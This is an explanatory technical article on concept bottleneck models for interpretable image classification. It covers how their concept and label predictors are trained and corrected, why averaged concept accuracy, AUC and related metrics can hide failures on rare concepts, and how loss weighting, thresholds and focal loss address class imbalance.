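# Concept accuracy and final-prediction accuracy in concept-based interpretable models

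## How concept-based models make and explain a prediction

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. It first predicts concepts, which are properties that people have names for, such as "bone spur" or "red wing", and then predicts a label from those concepts. Most image classifiers are black-box models. These neural networks compute a label from pixels, and the numbers in between have no agreed meaning. With a concept-based model, a user can read the concepts as reasons for the label and can change one to see whether the label changes too.

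Around 2009, researchers were already using human-named attributes to recognise faces and identify animals, but black-box networks soon became more accurate than these systems. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. A model that predicts the label from the predicted concepts alone is called a concept bottleneck model (CBM). The literature has grown quickly since. Of the more than 100 papers that *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews, two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025, and over 80% deal only with images.

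### From x-ray to severity grade

Koh and colleagues' main example is knee osteoarthritis, a degenerative joint disease. Radiologists grade its severity from an x-ray by looking for signs such as a narrowed space between the bones, bone spurs, and hardening of the bone under the cartilage. The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study, and include 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. Each observation has a severity grade from 0 to 3 (the team merged the two lowest grades of the usual five-level scale) and radiologists' scores for the individual signs. The team used ten of these signs as concepts.

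Here x is the x-ray, c is the list of ten true concept values and y is the true grade. The concept detector, g, is an image network that maps the x-ray to ten predicted values, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor, f, is a much smaller network that maps those ten values to a predicted grade, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). Because f has no access to the x-ray, anything in the image that affects the predicted grade has to pass through the ten values, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck".

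A made-up miniature shows how the explanation works. Suppose there are only two concepts and the label predictor is

```
severity = 0.9 × narrowing + 0.7 × bone spur
```

If the detector gives narrowing a score of 1 and bone spur a score of 0, the predicted severity is 0.9, and all of it comes from the narrowing. A radiologist who sees a grade-2 spur on the film knows which input to distrust. (The real label predictor for the x-rays had three layers, so its arithmetic is not so easy to read off. Most later models use a single linear layer, as in the miniature.)

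Koh and colleagues define task accuracy as how accurately f(g(x)) predicts y, and concept accuracy as how accurately g(x) predicts c, averaged over the concepts. One can change without the other, because task accuracy compares only the final grade with the radiologist's and does not directly test the ten concept predictions.

"End-to-end" means different things when applied to accuracy and to models. End-to-end accuracy is another name for task accuracy, which is measured by giving a classifier raw images and comparing its final labels with the true ones. Every classifier has an end-to-end accuracy, whether or not it uses concepts. Koh and colleagues use "end-to-end model" to mean a black-box model, so a CBM can have high end-to-end accuracy without being an end-to-end model in this sense. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) also applies the phrase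 to a concept-based model when a single optimisation trains both of its halves.

### Three ways to train the two halves

Training requires examples that carry concept labels as well as final labels. At test time nobody has to supply concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes, which differ in what the label predictor receives during training and in whether errors on the label can alter the detector. With L_Y as the penalty for a wrong label, L_C as the penalty for a wrong concept, and every sum running over the training examples (and, for L_C, over the concepts too):

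```
independent   g minimises  Σ L_C( g(x), c )
              f minimises  Σ L_Y( f(c), y )

sequential    g minimises  Σ L_C( g(x), c ),  then stays fixed
              f minimises  Σ L_Y( f(g(x)), y )

joint         f and g together minimise
              Σ L_Y( f(g(x)), y )  +  λ Σ L_C( g(x), c )
```

Independent training fits the label predictor to the radiologists' concept values, but at test time the predictor receives the detector's imperfect values, which have a different distribution. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training the label predictor on the detector's output, so it can compensate for the detector's typical errors. Joint training also adjusts the detector in response to errors in the final grade. The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors relative to label errors. As λ approaches zero, concept errors stop affecting training and the model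 becomes a black box with a narrow layer. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues picked the λ with the best task accuracy among models that kept high concept accuracy on validation data, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for a second task, bird identification.

When λ is small, joint training will shift the "bone spur" score away from bone spurs if that helps predict the grade. The score then contains leakage, which is information about the label beyond what the concept's name expresses. Knab and colleagues find that joint and sequential training are both widely used and that no training scheme dominates.

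### Hard scores, soft scores and embeddings

The x-ray concepts have graded values. Many other concepts are either present or absent, and for these the detector computes an unbounded number, the logit, which the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts into a probability. This probability is the soft score, and converting it to 0 or 1, usually with a threshold of 0.5, gives the hard score. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines a hard CBM as one whose label predictor accepts only binary concepts at test time. With a threshold of 0.5, that predictor receives a 1 for probabilities of both 0.55 and 0.99, whereas a soft CBM's predictor receives the probabilities themselves. The difference between them may be useful evidence of uncertainty, but it also makes leakage possible.

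Koh and colleagues fed raw logits, rather than probabilities, to the label predictor in their sequential and joint bird models. When they switched the joint model to probabilities, its species error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspected that the sigmoid made optimisation harder. Some form of continuous score remains the norm, according to Knab and colleagues' survey.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues widened the channel with the concept embedding model (CEM). For each concept the network computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and from the pair it computes a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

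```
p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector)
```

so that with vectors of length 16 it gets sixteen numbers per concept and not one. The user still sees only p. This helps most when the named concepts do not contain everything the label depends on: task accuracy rose well above that of ordinary CBMs on such tasks, while average concept accuracy stayed about the same. It also means that the displayed probability is no longer the whole of what the label predictor reads.

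### The results of 2020

The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape as concepts. Every picture of a species has the same concept labels (class-level labels), whereas the x-ray labels record a radiologist's scores for each knee (instance-level labels). Koh and colleagues reported root mean square error (RMSE) in the x-ray columns and the share of wrong answers in the bird columns, so lower is better in every column.

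| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Black box | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) |

A black-box model has no concept outputs, so for the last row the team fitted a linear probe, a simple linear model that predicts each concept from the network's internal activations. The probe did clearly worse than the bottleneck models at predicting concepts.

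The joint and sequential models graded x-rays slightly better than the black box. On birds, the joint model named the species correctly in 80.1% of cases, against 82.5% for the black box, a modest loss for a model with a readable middle layer. This comparable accuracy was the paper's main news in 2020, when many assumed that concept-based interpretability had to reduce accuracy. A bird concept error of 0.031 means about three and a half wrong attributes out of 112 per photograph. The x-ray concepts are scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation, so an RMSE of 0.543 means a typical error of roughly half a standard deviation, which is considerably less precise than the bird figure suggests.

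These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and the bird results may be hard to reproduce exactly. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the independent and sequential baselines reached 70.38% and 69.87% on the dataset's official split, about six points below the 76.0% and 75.7% implied by the table. A gap of two or three points between concept-based models from different papers is probably weak evidence that one is better.

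### Correcting a concept

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a corrected value and recomputes the label. If the radiologist in the example above changes bone spur from 0 to 2, the severity becomes 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.3. Nothing else in the model changes, and no retraining is needed. In a CEM, an intervention sets p to 0 or 1, so the label predictor receives the pure "absent" or "present" vector. Logits have no natural corrected value, so for models that pass them on, Koh and colleagues substituted the 5th or 95th percentile of the concept's logit over the training data.

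Editing a concept score changes only the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score can still make the predicted grade more accurate, though reducing the swelling itself would not cure the arthritis.

The intervention tests used an oracle, a stand-in for an expert who always supplies the recorded true value. Correcting just two x-ray concepts, in an order chosen on validation data, cut the grade's RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The independent model did best once the oracle had replaced all ten x-ray concepts, as expected, since its label predictor had trained on true values. In a joint x-ray model with λ lowered to 0.01, however, replacing predicted concepts with true values slightly *increased* the error, because the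 label predictor had adapted to scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after and had not trained on true values.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define an intervention as harmful if it increases the expected label loss. Formally, correcting the concepts in a set S is harmful if R(S) − R(∅) > 0, where R(S) is that loss after the corrections and R(∅) is the loss without them. They also found that training a model to do well when every concept is corrected does not reliably prevent this harm when a user corrects only some, as users will when there are a hundred concepts.

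Real users also make mistakes when they correct concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people in total, some of whom could edit a CBM's six concepts while classifying emails or sparrows. On the sparrows, participants edited 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the right ones. They classified 88% of the birds correctly when they made an edit and 79% when they made none. On the emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement, editing brought no gain. About a third of the people who could edit never did. Because participants chose when to intervene, the nine-point difference on sparrows does not isolate the effect of editing, but it suggests that people can find wrong concepts when the concepts are easy to see.

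### What concept accuracy was supposed to guarantee

All of this depends on each score measuring the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues stated that the validity of interventions depends on how well the predicted concepts align with the true ones, which one can estimate from concept accuracy on held-out data. From the low concept errors in the table, they inferred that their models' concepts were aligned with the true ones and that interventions might therefore work. The oracle experiments largely supported this.

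They qualified the inference in a footnote, noting that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still achieve high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed. If bone spurs and narrowed joints nearly always occur together in the data, a detector that looks only at the joint space will score well on both concepts. Later in the paper, to explain why two models with similar accuracies responded differently to interventions, they suggested that average concept accuracy might not show differences between individual concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, go further and judge that task and concept accuracy alone are poor proxies for interpretability.

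The average concept error reported for the x-rays covers only ten of the eighteen signs that radiologists in the Osteoarthritis Initiative had scored besides the overall grade. Koh and colleagues dropped the other eight, including cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training data. That left too few positive examples to learn from, and including these signs had made the predicted grades less accurate.

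For the concepts that are kept, an average error does not show how the errors are distributed. A bird concept error of 0.031 could come from a detector that is slightly unreliable on all 112 attributes, or from one that is perfect on 108, always wrong on three and wrong about half the time on the last. Koh and colleagues plotted the accuracy of each concept separately, and none looked bad. But for an attribute that most birds lack, nearly all the correct answers are "absent", so accuracy says little about how often the detector finds the attribute on the few birds that have it.

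## Measuring accuracy on rare concepts

A concept's prevalence is the share of examples in which it is present. When it is low, some measures reveal that a detector misses the concept and others hide it. For a concept that is either present or absent, most measures come from one confusion table, which counts the four possible outcomes on the test images:

| | Predicted present | Predicted absent |
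|---|---|---|
| Concept present | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| Concept absent | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

The top row adds up to the concept's support, the number of test images in which the concept is present. Dividing the support by the total number of images, N, gives the prevalence, π.

### Two detectors for one rare concept

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 x-rays show a bone cyst. One detector predicts "absent" for every x-ray, so it is right about the 9,900 without a cyst and wrong about the 100 with one. A more useful detector finds 90 of the 100 cysts but also reports a cyst in 495 x-rays that have none.

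| Measure | Formula | Never fires | Finds 90, with 495 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 99.0% | 94.95% |
| Majority baseline | larger of π and 1 − π | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 95% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined (0/0) | 15.4% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0% | 26.3% |
| Balanced recall | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 92.5% |

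The detector that never finds a cyst is four percentage points more accurate because accuracy weights all errors equally. It misses 100 cysts, while the other detector misses only 10 but raises 495 false alarms, for a total of 505 errors.

The majority baseline is the accuracy of a predictor that always gives the most common value. Here it is 99%, which the detector that never fires only matches. For any concept present in fewer than half of the images, the baseline equals (TN + FP) / N, while accuracy equals (TN + TP) / N. Accuracy therefore exceeds the baseline only when TP exceeds FP, meaning more than half of the detections are correct. A screening tool that finds 90% of the cases of a rare sign can be useful even if most of its detections are wrong and its accuracy is therefore below the baseline.

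Baselines this high occur in real benchmarks. Koh and colleagues kept only bird attributes present in at least 10 of the 200 species. An attribute present in exactly 10 species appears in about 5% of the photographs, so a detector that always predicts it is absent is about 95% accurate. An accuracy of 95% on a single attribute can therefore come from a good detector or a useless one, depending on how common the attribute is.

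Recall, the share of true occurrences that a detector finds, exposes the useless detector. However, it doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that always predicts "present" has a recall of 100%. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, doesn't count misses, so a detector that correctly flags one x-ray and no others has a precision of 100% but, in this example, a recall of 1%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low, but it does not show which. A detector with 90% precision and 15.4% recall would have the same F1 as the one in the table, 26.3%, but almost all of its errors would be misses. F1 also depends on prevalence. For a concept present in 80% of images, always predicting "present" gives an F1 of 89%.

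Balanced recall, which most papers call balanced accuracy, is the mean recall across all of a concept's values. For a yes-or-no concept, the recall of "absent" is the specificity. For a graded sign with three values, present in 90%, 8% and 2% of x-rays, always predicting the most common value gives 90% accuracy but only 33% balanced recall. *AnyBottle* (2026), which presents a method for choosing a small set of concepts, uses balanced recall to score final labels because several of its datasets have unbalanced classes. The weakness of balanced recall, as the table shows, is that a detector can score 92.5% when about 85% of its detections are wrong.

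### How an average absorbs a rare concept

Pooled concept accuracy is the share of correct predictions over all N images and all K concepts together:

```
pooled accuracy = (number of correct concept predictions) / (K × N)
```

Suppose the cyst is one of ten concepts, and each of the other nine is present in half of the x-rays and has an accuracy of 95%. With the detector that never finds a cyst, pooled accuracy is (9 × 95 + 99) / 10 = 95.4%, which is higher than the average for the other nine concepts even though the model cannot detect cysts. Replacing that detector with the one that finds 90 cysts lowers pooled accuracy to just under 95.0%, so a developer who chose between the two models by pooled accuracy would wrongly choose the one that never finds a cyst.

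Comparing the pooled accuracy with a pooled baseline does not help much. The pooled baseline here is (9 × 50 + 99) / 10 = 54.9%, far below the pooled accuracy of 95.4%, even though the accuracy on cysts only equals its own baseline. Each concept's accuracy has to be compared with the baseline for that concept.

Adding concepts makes the failure even harder to see in pooled accuracy. With K concepts, missing every occurrence of one with prevalence π lowers pooled accuracy by π/K. For a bird attribute present in 5% of photographs, among 112 attributes, the drop is less than 0.05 percentage points. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, also consider pooled concept accuracy misleading for unbalanced clinical data, in their case facial signs of pain in sheep.

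Pooled recall can also hide failure on a rare concept. If the model has a recall of 95% on each of the nine common concepts but misses all 100 cysts, it finds 42,750 of 45,100 occurrences, for a pooled recall of 94.8%. Averaging the recalls of the ten concepts instead gives 85.5%, because the cyst then counts as much as any other concept. But that average alone does not show whether the model failed completely on one concept or was mediocre on all ten.

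Rarity has less effect on the x-ray errors that Koh and colleagues report, because these are in units of each sign's standard deviation. Always predicting the average value gives a root mean square error of about 1, however rare the sign is. Averaging over signs can still hide a failure on one of them. If nine signs had an error of 0.49 and one had an error of 1, the mean would be 0.54, almost exactly what the joint model scored.

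### Precision at low prevalence

The 15.4% precision in the example comes mostly from the low prevalence of cysts. Writing r for recall and s for specificity, the formula for precision becomes:

```
precision = r × π / ( r × π + (1 − s) × (1 − π) )
```

The first term in the denominator is the share of all images that are correct detections, and the second is the share that are false alarms. With r = 0.90 and s = 0.95, the result depends on prevalence as follows:

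| Prevalence | Correct detections per 10,000 images | False alarms per 10,000 images | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

Recall, specificity and balanced recall are the same in every row. A developer who tests this detector on equal numbers of positive and negative images will measure a precision of about 95%. If the concept is present in 1% of the images that users later supply, about 85% of the detections will be wrong. Raising precision to 50% at that prevalence, with recall unchanged, would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%, a specificity of about 99.1%.

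False alarms matter in a concept-based model even when they do little harm to the final label's accuracy, because users read the detected concepts as reasons for the label. If precision is 15%, a radiologist who checks each reported cyst against the x-ray will usually find no cyst, and may stop checking.

### Comparing scores without a threshold

Every measure so far requires hard predictions, which usually come from comparing a score with a threshold. AUC avoids the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, with ties counting as half:

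```
AUC = P(score with concept > score without)
      + ½ × P(score with concept = score without)
```

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. An AUC of 1 means that every image with the concept scores above every image without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, argue for using AUC instead of accuracy. They write that accuracy is "unsuitable for unbalanced concepts" and that AUC is robust to imbalance. Accuracy also requires binary predictions, and the models they compared had concept labels from different image-and-text networks, some of which gave yes-or-no answers and others similarity scores with no natural threshold. They therefore computed the AUC of each concept and averaged it over all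 the concepts in the bottleneck.

They are right to object to accuracy. A detector that gives every x-ray the same low score has 99% accuracy on cysts but an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. AUC is also robust to imbalance, in the sense that adding more images with or without the concept, drawn from the same sources, does not change its expected value. This is because AUC compares pairs of images, one with the concept and one without.

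AUC doesn't measure precision for the same reason. If the only scores are 0 and 1, AUC reduces to balanced recall, so the detector that finds 90 cysts has an AUC of 0.925. Most readers would consider that a good result, even though 85% of the detector's detections are wrong.

A better threshold does not always solve the problem. Suppose a detector gives its 198 highest scores to x-rays without cysts, its next 100 scores to the x-rays with cysts, and lower scores to the rest. Each x-ray with a cyst then outranks 9,702 of the 9,900 without one, so the AUC is 0.98. Yet the highest precision at any threshold is 100 out of 298, or 34%. With equal numbers of positive and negative images, the same kind of ranking and AUC would allow a precision of 98%.

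The area under the precision-recall curve does reflect this difference. One estimates it by ranking the images by score and averaging the precision at each image that has the concept. The ranking with 198 false alarms at the top gets 0.19, and its counterpart on the balanced set gets 0.92. The drawback is that a random ranking's score depends on prevalence. It is about 0.01 for a concept present in 1% of images and about 0.5 for one present in half. A value of 0.4 would be well above chance for the rare concept but below chance for the common one, so an average over concepts of very different prevalence is hard to interpret.

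Neither area measures a detector's performance at the threshold in use. Suppose the detector gives every x-ray with a cyst a probability of 0.30 and every other x-ray 0.10. Both areas equal 1, the best possible value. At the usual threshold of 0.5, however, the detector misses every cyst, so its recall is 0. A user would see "absent" every time, and a hard CBM would pass a 0 to its label predictor. A soft CBM could still use the difference between 0.30 and 0.10. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would correct all of this detector's errors, but it would not help a detector that gives every x-ray the same score.

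A mean AUC can also hide a concept that the model predicts poorly. If 111 concepts have an AUC of 0.95 and one has an AUC of 0.5, the mean is 0.946. Debole and colleagues' choice of AUC therefore works for comparing models whose scores are on different scales, but it does not establish that a rare concept is usable. Establishing that also requires the concept's own recall and precision, measured at the threshold in use and at a realistic prevalence. The team switched to precision and recall, averaged over concepts, when it assessed the image-and-text networks' labels, because yes-or-no answers have no threshold to vary.

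### Images with every concept right

All the measures above score one concept at a time across images, but a user usually reads all the concepts for one image. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) pointed out that averages over concepts do not show how errors are spread over images. In their example, a model predicts two concepts, each with 90% accuracy. If the errors always fall on the same images, 10% of the images have an error. If the errors never coincide, 20% do, and the team reasoned that label accuracy on a task that needs both concepts could not then exceed 80%.

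One proposed measure, misprediction overlap, is the share of images with at least m wrong concepts. At m = 1, it equals one minus the share of images with all K concepts correct. Summing it over m from 1 to K gives the mean number of wrong concepts per image, so if two models have the same average concept error, their overlap values can differ only in how those errors are spread across images. The count can also be limited to the concepts that the task needs.

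The 3.4% concept error of Koh and colleagues' independent and sequential bird models comes to 0.034 × 112 ≈ 3.8 wrong attributes per photograph. If errors were independent and equally likely for every attribute, the share of photographs with all attributes right would be

```
(1 − 0.034)^112 ≈ 0.02
```

or about 2%. The same assumption implies four or more errors in about 53% of photographs. Kazhdan and colleagues built a tool that reads concepts out of an already trained network, and it predicted the bird attributes less accurately than Koh and colleagues' sequential model did. Yet it made four or more errors in only 25% of the test photographs, so its errors cannot have been independent.

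In *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024) directly reported the share of images with every concept correct, which they called "overall concept accuracy". They trained their own versions of a CBM and a CEM and compared them with an energy-based model (ECBM). The ECBM assigns a number, the energy, to each combination of image, concepts and label, and chooses the concepts and label together by searching for the combination with the lowest energy. Besides the bird dataset, they used AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In the table below, the independent-error column and the last column are calculated from the reported accuracies.

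| Dataset and model | Concepts | Pooled accuracy | All right if errors were independent | All right, as reported | Mean errors in images with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, CBM | 112 | 96.4% | 1.6% | 36.4% | 6.3 |
| Birds, CEM | 112 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 39.6% | 6.5 |
| Birds, ECBM | 112 | 97.3% | 4.7% | 71.3% | 10.5 |
| AwA2, CBM | 85 | 97.9% | 16% | 80.3% | 9.1 |
| CelebA, CBM | 8 | 83.7% | 24% | 38.1% | 2.1 |

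Nearly two-thirds of the bird photographs thus have at least one wrong attribute, despite a pooled accuracy of 96.4%. If the errors were independent, at most about 1.6% of the photographs would be fully correct. This limit holds even if some attributes are harder than others, because for a given average accuracy, the product of the individual accuracies is largest when they are all equal. The errors must therefore cluster in the same photographs. The CBM makes about four errors per photograph on average, but over a third of the photographs have none and the rest average more than six.

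The class-level labels probably explain much of this clustering. Koh and colleagues set them by majority vote within each species, which introduces its own artefacts, as Saralajew and colleagues note. If a detector has in effect learned to recognise species, it will get all 112 attributes right when it recognises the bird, but it will mislabel every attribute on which two species differ when it confuses them.

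The ECBM's results fit this account. Xu and colleagues attribute its high all-right share to its use of relations between concepts, where one correct prediction helps to correct others. The ECBM does make fewer errors overall, about 3.0 per photograph against the CBM's 4.0, but most of its advantage in all-right share comes from concentrating those errors in 29% of the photographs, at about ten each. This pattern would be expected from a model that tends to choose the complete attribute list of some species, whether or not it is the right species. On the faces, where each photograph has its own labels, the all-right share is much closer to what independent errors would give, though having only eight concepts also leaves less room for clustering.

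The all-right share also varies more between training runs than pooled accuracy does. Over five runs of the bird CBM, the standard deviation was 7 percentage points for the all-right share and 0.2 for pooled accuracy. A difference of a few points in the all-right share between models, such as that between the CBM and the CEM, may therefore be due to chance.

The share of images with every concept predicted correctly is a strict measure, but it is of little help with rare concepts. Xu and colleagues followed earlier work in using only the eight most balanced of CelebA's forty face attributes, so their CelebA results include no rare concepts. In datasets that do include them, an image with one error counts the same as an image with fifty, and failing to detect a rare concept can affect only the images in which it occurs. A detector that misses all 100 cysts in 10,000 x-rays lowers the share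 by at most one percentage point.

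## How imbalanced training data makes models miss rare concepts

Most detectors of yes-or-no concepts train on binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct answer. For a concept label c (1 if present, 0 if absent) and a predicted probability q, the loss is

```
L(q, c) = − c × log q − (1 − c) × log(1 − q)
```

A detector minimises this loss by giving accurate probabilities. For a rare concept, these probabilities are usually low, so a threshold of 0.5 marks the concept as absent for nearly every input.

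### Why accurate probabilities stay below 0.5

Among images that show the same evidence, let p be the share that have the concept. If the detector gives them all the score q, its average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. The best score is therefore the true probability of the concept given the evidence, known as the posterior.

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 x-rays show a bone cyst, and that the only visible evidence is a faint shadow. The shadow appears in 60% of the x-rays with a cyst and 2% of the others, so it appears in 60 x-rays with a cyst and 198 without. The best score for an x-ray with a shadow is therefore 60/258, or 0.23, so the detector never reports a cyst, even though the shadow is 30 times as common in x-rays that show one.

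Bayes' rule, written with odds, gives the general condition:

```
p / (1 − p)  =  π / (1 − π)  ×  (how many times likelier the evidence is
                                 with the concept than without it)
```

At a prevalence π of 1%, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely when the concept is present as when it is absent for p to exceed 0.5. At 50% prevalence, it only has to be more likely when the concept is present. Unmistakable evidence raises p above 0.5 at any prevalence, so the detector mostly misses the ambiguous cases.

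If accuracy is the goal, it is right not to report a cyst here, because reporting one for all 258 shadows would correct 60 errors and add 198. More data or a larger network would not change this unless it revealed better evidence.

### Few positives and a small share of the loss

Real detectors also have to learn what the evidence looks like, and rarity makes that harder. Networks train on small batches of images. With a batch size of 64 and a prevalence of 0.5%, the share of batches without a single positive example is

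```
(1 − 0.005)^64 ≈ 0.73
```

In those batches, every update for this concept lowers its score. The remaining batches raise it again, and the effects balance over a full pass through the data, so empty batches make the detector's training erratic but do not bias it by themselves. The more basic problem is the small number of distinct examples. The bird dataset has 5,994 training photographs, and 0.5% of that is about 30.

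A rare concept also contributes little to the total loss. A detector that outputs the concept's prevalence for every image has an average loss of 0.69 if the concept is present in half the images, but only 0.03 if it is present in 0.5% of them. Perfect detection of the rare concept can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.03.

In joint training, this small gain competes with the label loss. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model multiplied each concept's loss by 0.01, which would shrink the possible gain to about 0.0003. By comparison, guessing at random among 200 species gives a label loss of 5.3. Learning an image feature that makes the species slightly easier to predict can easily reduce the total loss more than learning a rare concept, so the detector may never learn the concept unless it also helps predict the label.

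### Weighting the positives

The most direct remedy is to multiply the loss on every positive example by a weight w. The average loss for images with posterior p becomes −w p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Setting its derivative to zero gives wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore

```
q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)
```

This score exceeds 0.5 when wp exceeds 1 − p, or equivalently when p exceeds 1/(1 + w). A common choice for w is the number of negative examples divided by the number of positive ones. The threshold on p then equals the concept's prevalence, so the detector predicts the concept whenever the evidence raises its probability above that level. This rule gives the highest balanced recall of any possible rule.

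For cysts, that weight is 99. The table shows the best possible scores in the example and those for focal loss, a remedy discussed below.

| Loss | Score with a shadow (258 x-rays, 60 cysts) | Score without a shadow (9,742 x-rays, 40 cysts) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.23 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Focal, exponent 2 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Positives weighted by 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

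Weighting raises recall from 0 to 60%, but the detector also gives 198 false alarms, its precision is 23%, and its accuracy falls from 99% to 97.6%. Its scores are also no longer calibrated, meaning they no longer match the actual frequencies. For example, only 23% of the x-rays that score 0.97 have a cyst.

The lost calibration matters most when the label predictor was trained on true concept values of 0 and 1, as in independent training. Suppose a linear label predictor adds 0.5 to the severity grade for a cyst. With unweighted scores, cysts add 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 to the average predicted grade, which is the correct amount. With weighted scores, they add 0.15, mostly because thousands of x-rays without a shadow now score 0.29. Weighted hard scores add nothing for those x-rays, but they add the full 0.5 for each of the 198 false alarms. Unweighted hard scores never add anything, even when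 there is a cyst.

Sequential training reduces the damage because the label predictor learns from the inflated scores and can give them a smaller coefficient. Another solution is to undo the weighting before passing the scores on:

```
p = q / (q + w × (1 − q))
```

This works because weighting changes an ideal detector's scores without changing how they rank the images, so the AUC stays the same. In a real network, weighting can also change which features the detector learns, which can make the detector better or worse.

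Weighting the loss is already common in this literature. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) used a weighted concept loss for unbalanced concepts and credited the practice to Koh and colleagues. In *DF-CBM*, Tsoumplekas, Vanian and colleagues (2026) built a deepfake detector that predicts signs of manipulation, such as distorted mouths, and then classifies the face as real or fake. They weighted each concept's positive examples by the ratio of negatives to positives. They also multiplied the loss by 0.15 wherever a fake image lacked a concept label, since annotators may not have mentioned an artefact that was there.

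Together, the two adjustments make a positive label on a fake image count 9/0.15 = 60 times as much as a negative one for a concept with nine negatives per positive. When an image is clearly fake, the detector should therefore report the concept once the probability of a positive label exceeds 1/61, or 1.6%. This low threshold is reasonable if annotators overlook most artefacts, but it will cause many false alarms if they overlook few.

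The model's balanced recall, averaged over its concepts, was 0.675, compared with 0.687 for an ordinary joint CBM, though its AUC was slightly higher. Both recall figures are closer to chance (0.5) than to 1. The comparison is between whole models, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights.

### What the other remedies change

For a calibrated detector, lowering a concept's threshold from 0.5 to 1/(1 + w) produces the same detections as training with weight w. Lowering the threshold requires no retraining, and a soft label predictor still receives accurate probabilities. But the threshold is hard to choose because doing so requires validation images that contain the concept. With only five such images, each one changes the measured recall by 20 percentage points.

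Resampling by showing each positive image w times has the same effect on the average loss as weighting it by w, and it leaves fewer batches without positives. But each image is labeled for every concept, so correcting one concept's frequency changes the frequency of others. For example, repeating the x-rays with cysts also repeats any bone spurs in them. Loss weights avoid this problem because they can be set separately for each concept in an image.

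*No One Left Behind* (2023), a paper on rare classes, lists the standard objections to both methods: repeating rare examples can cause overfitting to them, discarding common ones can cause underfitting, and reweighting makes the loss hard to optimise. The batches above illustrate the last problem. At 0.5% prevalence, most batches contain no positive example, and the usual weight for one is 199. At the start of training, when every score is near 0.5, a single positive example therefore pushes the detector about three times as hard as the other 63 images in its batch combined.

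**Focal loss** multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − the predicted probability of the correct answer)^γ. This shrinks the contribution of easy examples, which include most negatives for a rare concept. But it treats positives and negatives symmetrically, so the score that minimizes the expected loss is above 0.5 only when the concept is more likely present than absent. In the cyst example, focal loss with γ = 2 raises the score for a shadow from 0.23 to 0.39, which is still too low for the detector to report a cyst. Many versions therefore add a separate weight for positives, which changes how likely the concept must be for the score to pass 0.5.

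Focal loss can still help a network learn. *GrASP* (2025) used it in a system that predicts which data a database will need next, another task with few positives. Raising γ improved the share of correct predictions but made training less stable, and the final system used γ = 3 although γ = 5 scored higher.

**Comparing concepts with one another.** In *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) object that binary cross-entropy treats each concept separately and so ignores that some exclude others. Their additional loss is

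```
− log ( sum over present concepts of exp(s/τ)
        / sum over all concepts of exp(s/τ) )
```

where s is a concept's score and τ is a constant. Their model classified images more accurately than earlier CBMs, but this does not establish that it detects rare concepts better. The formula gives some reason for doubt. Because the numerator adds up all the present concepts, a few common ones with high scores can make the loss small while a rare one stays low.

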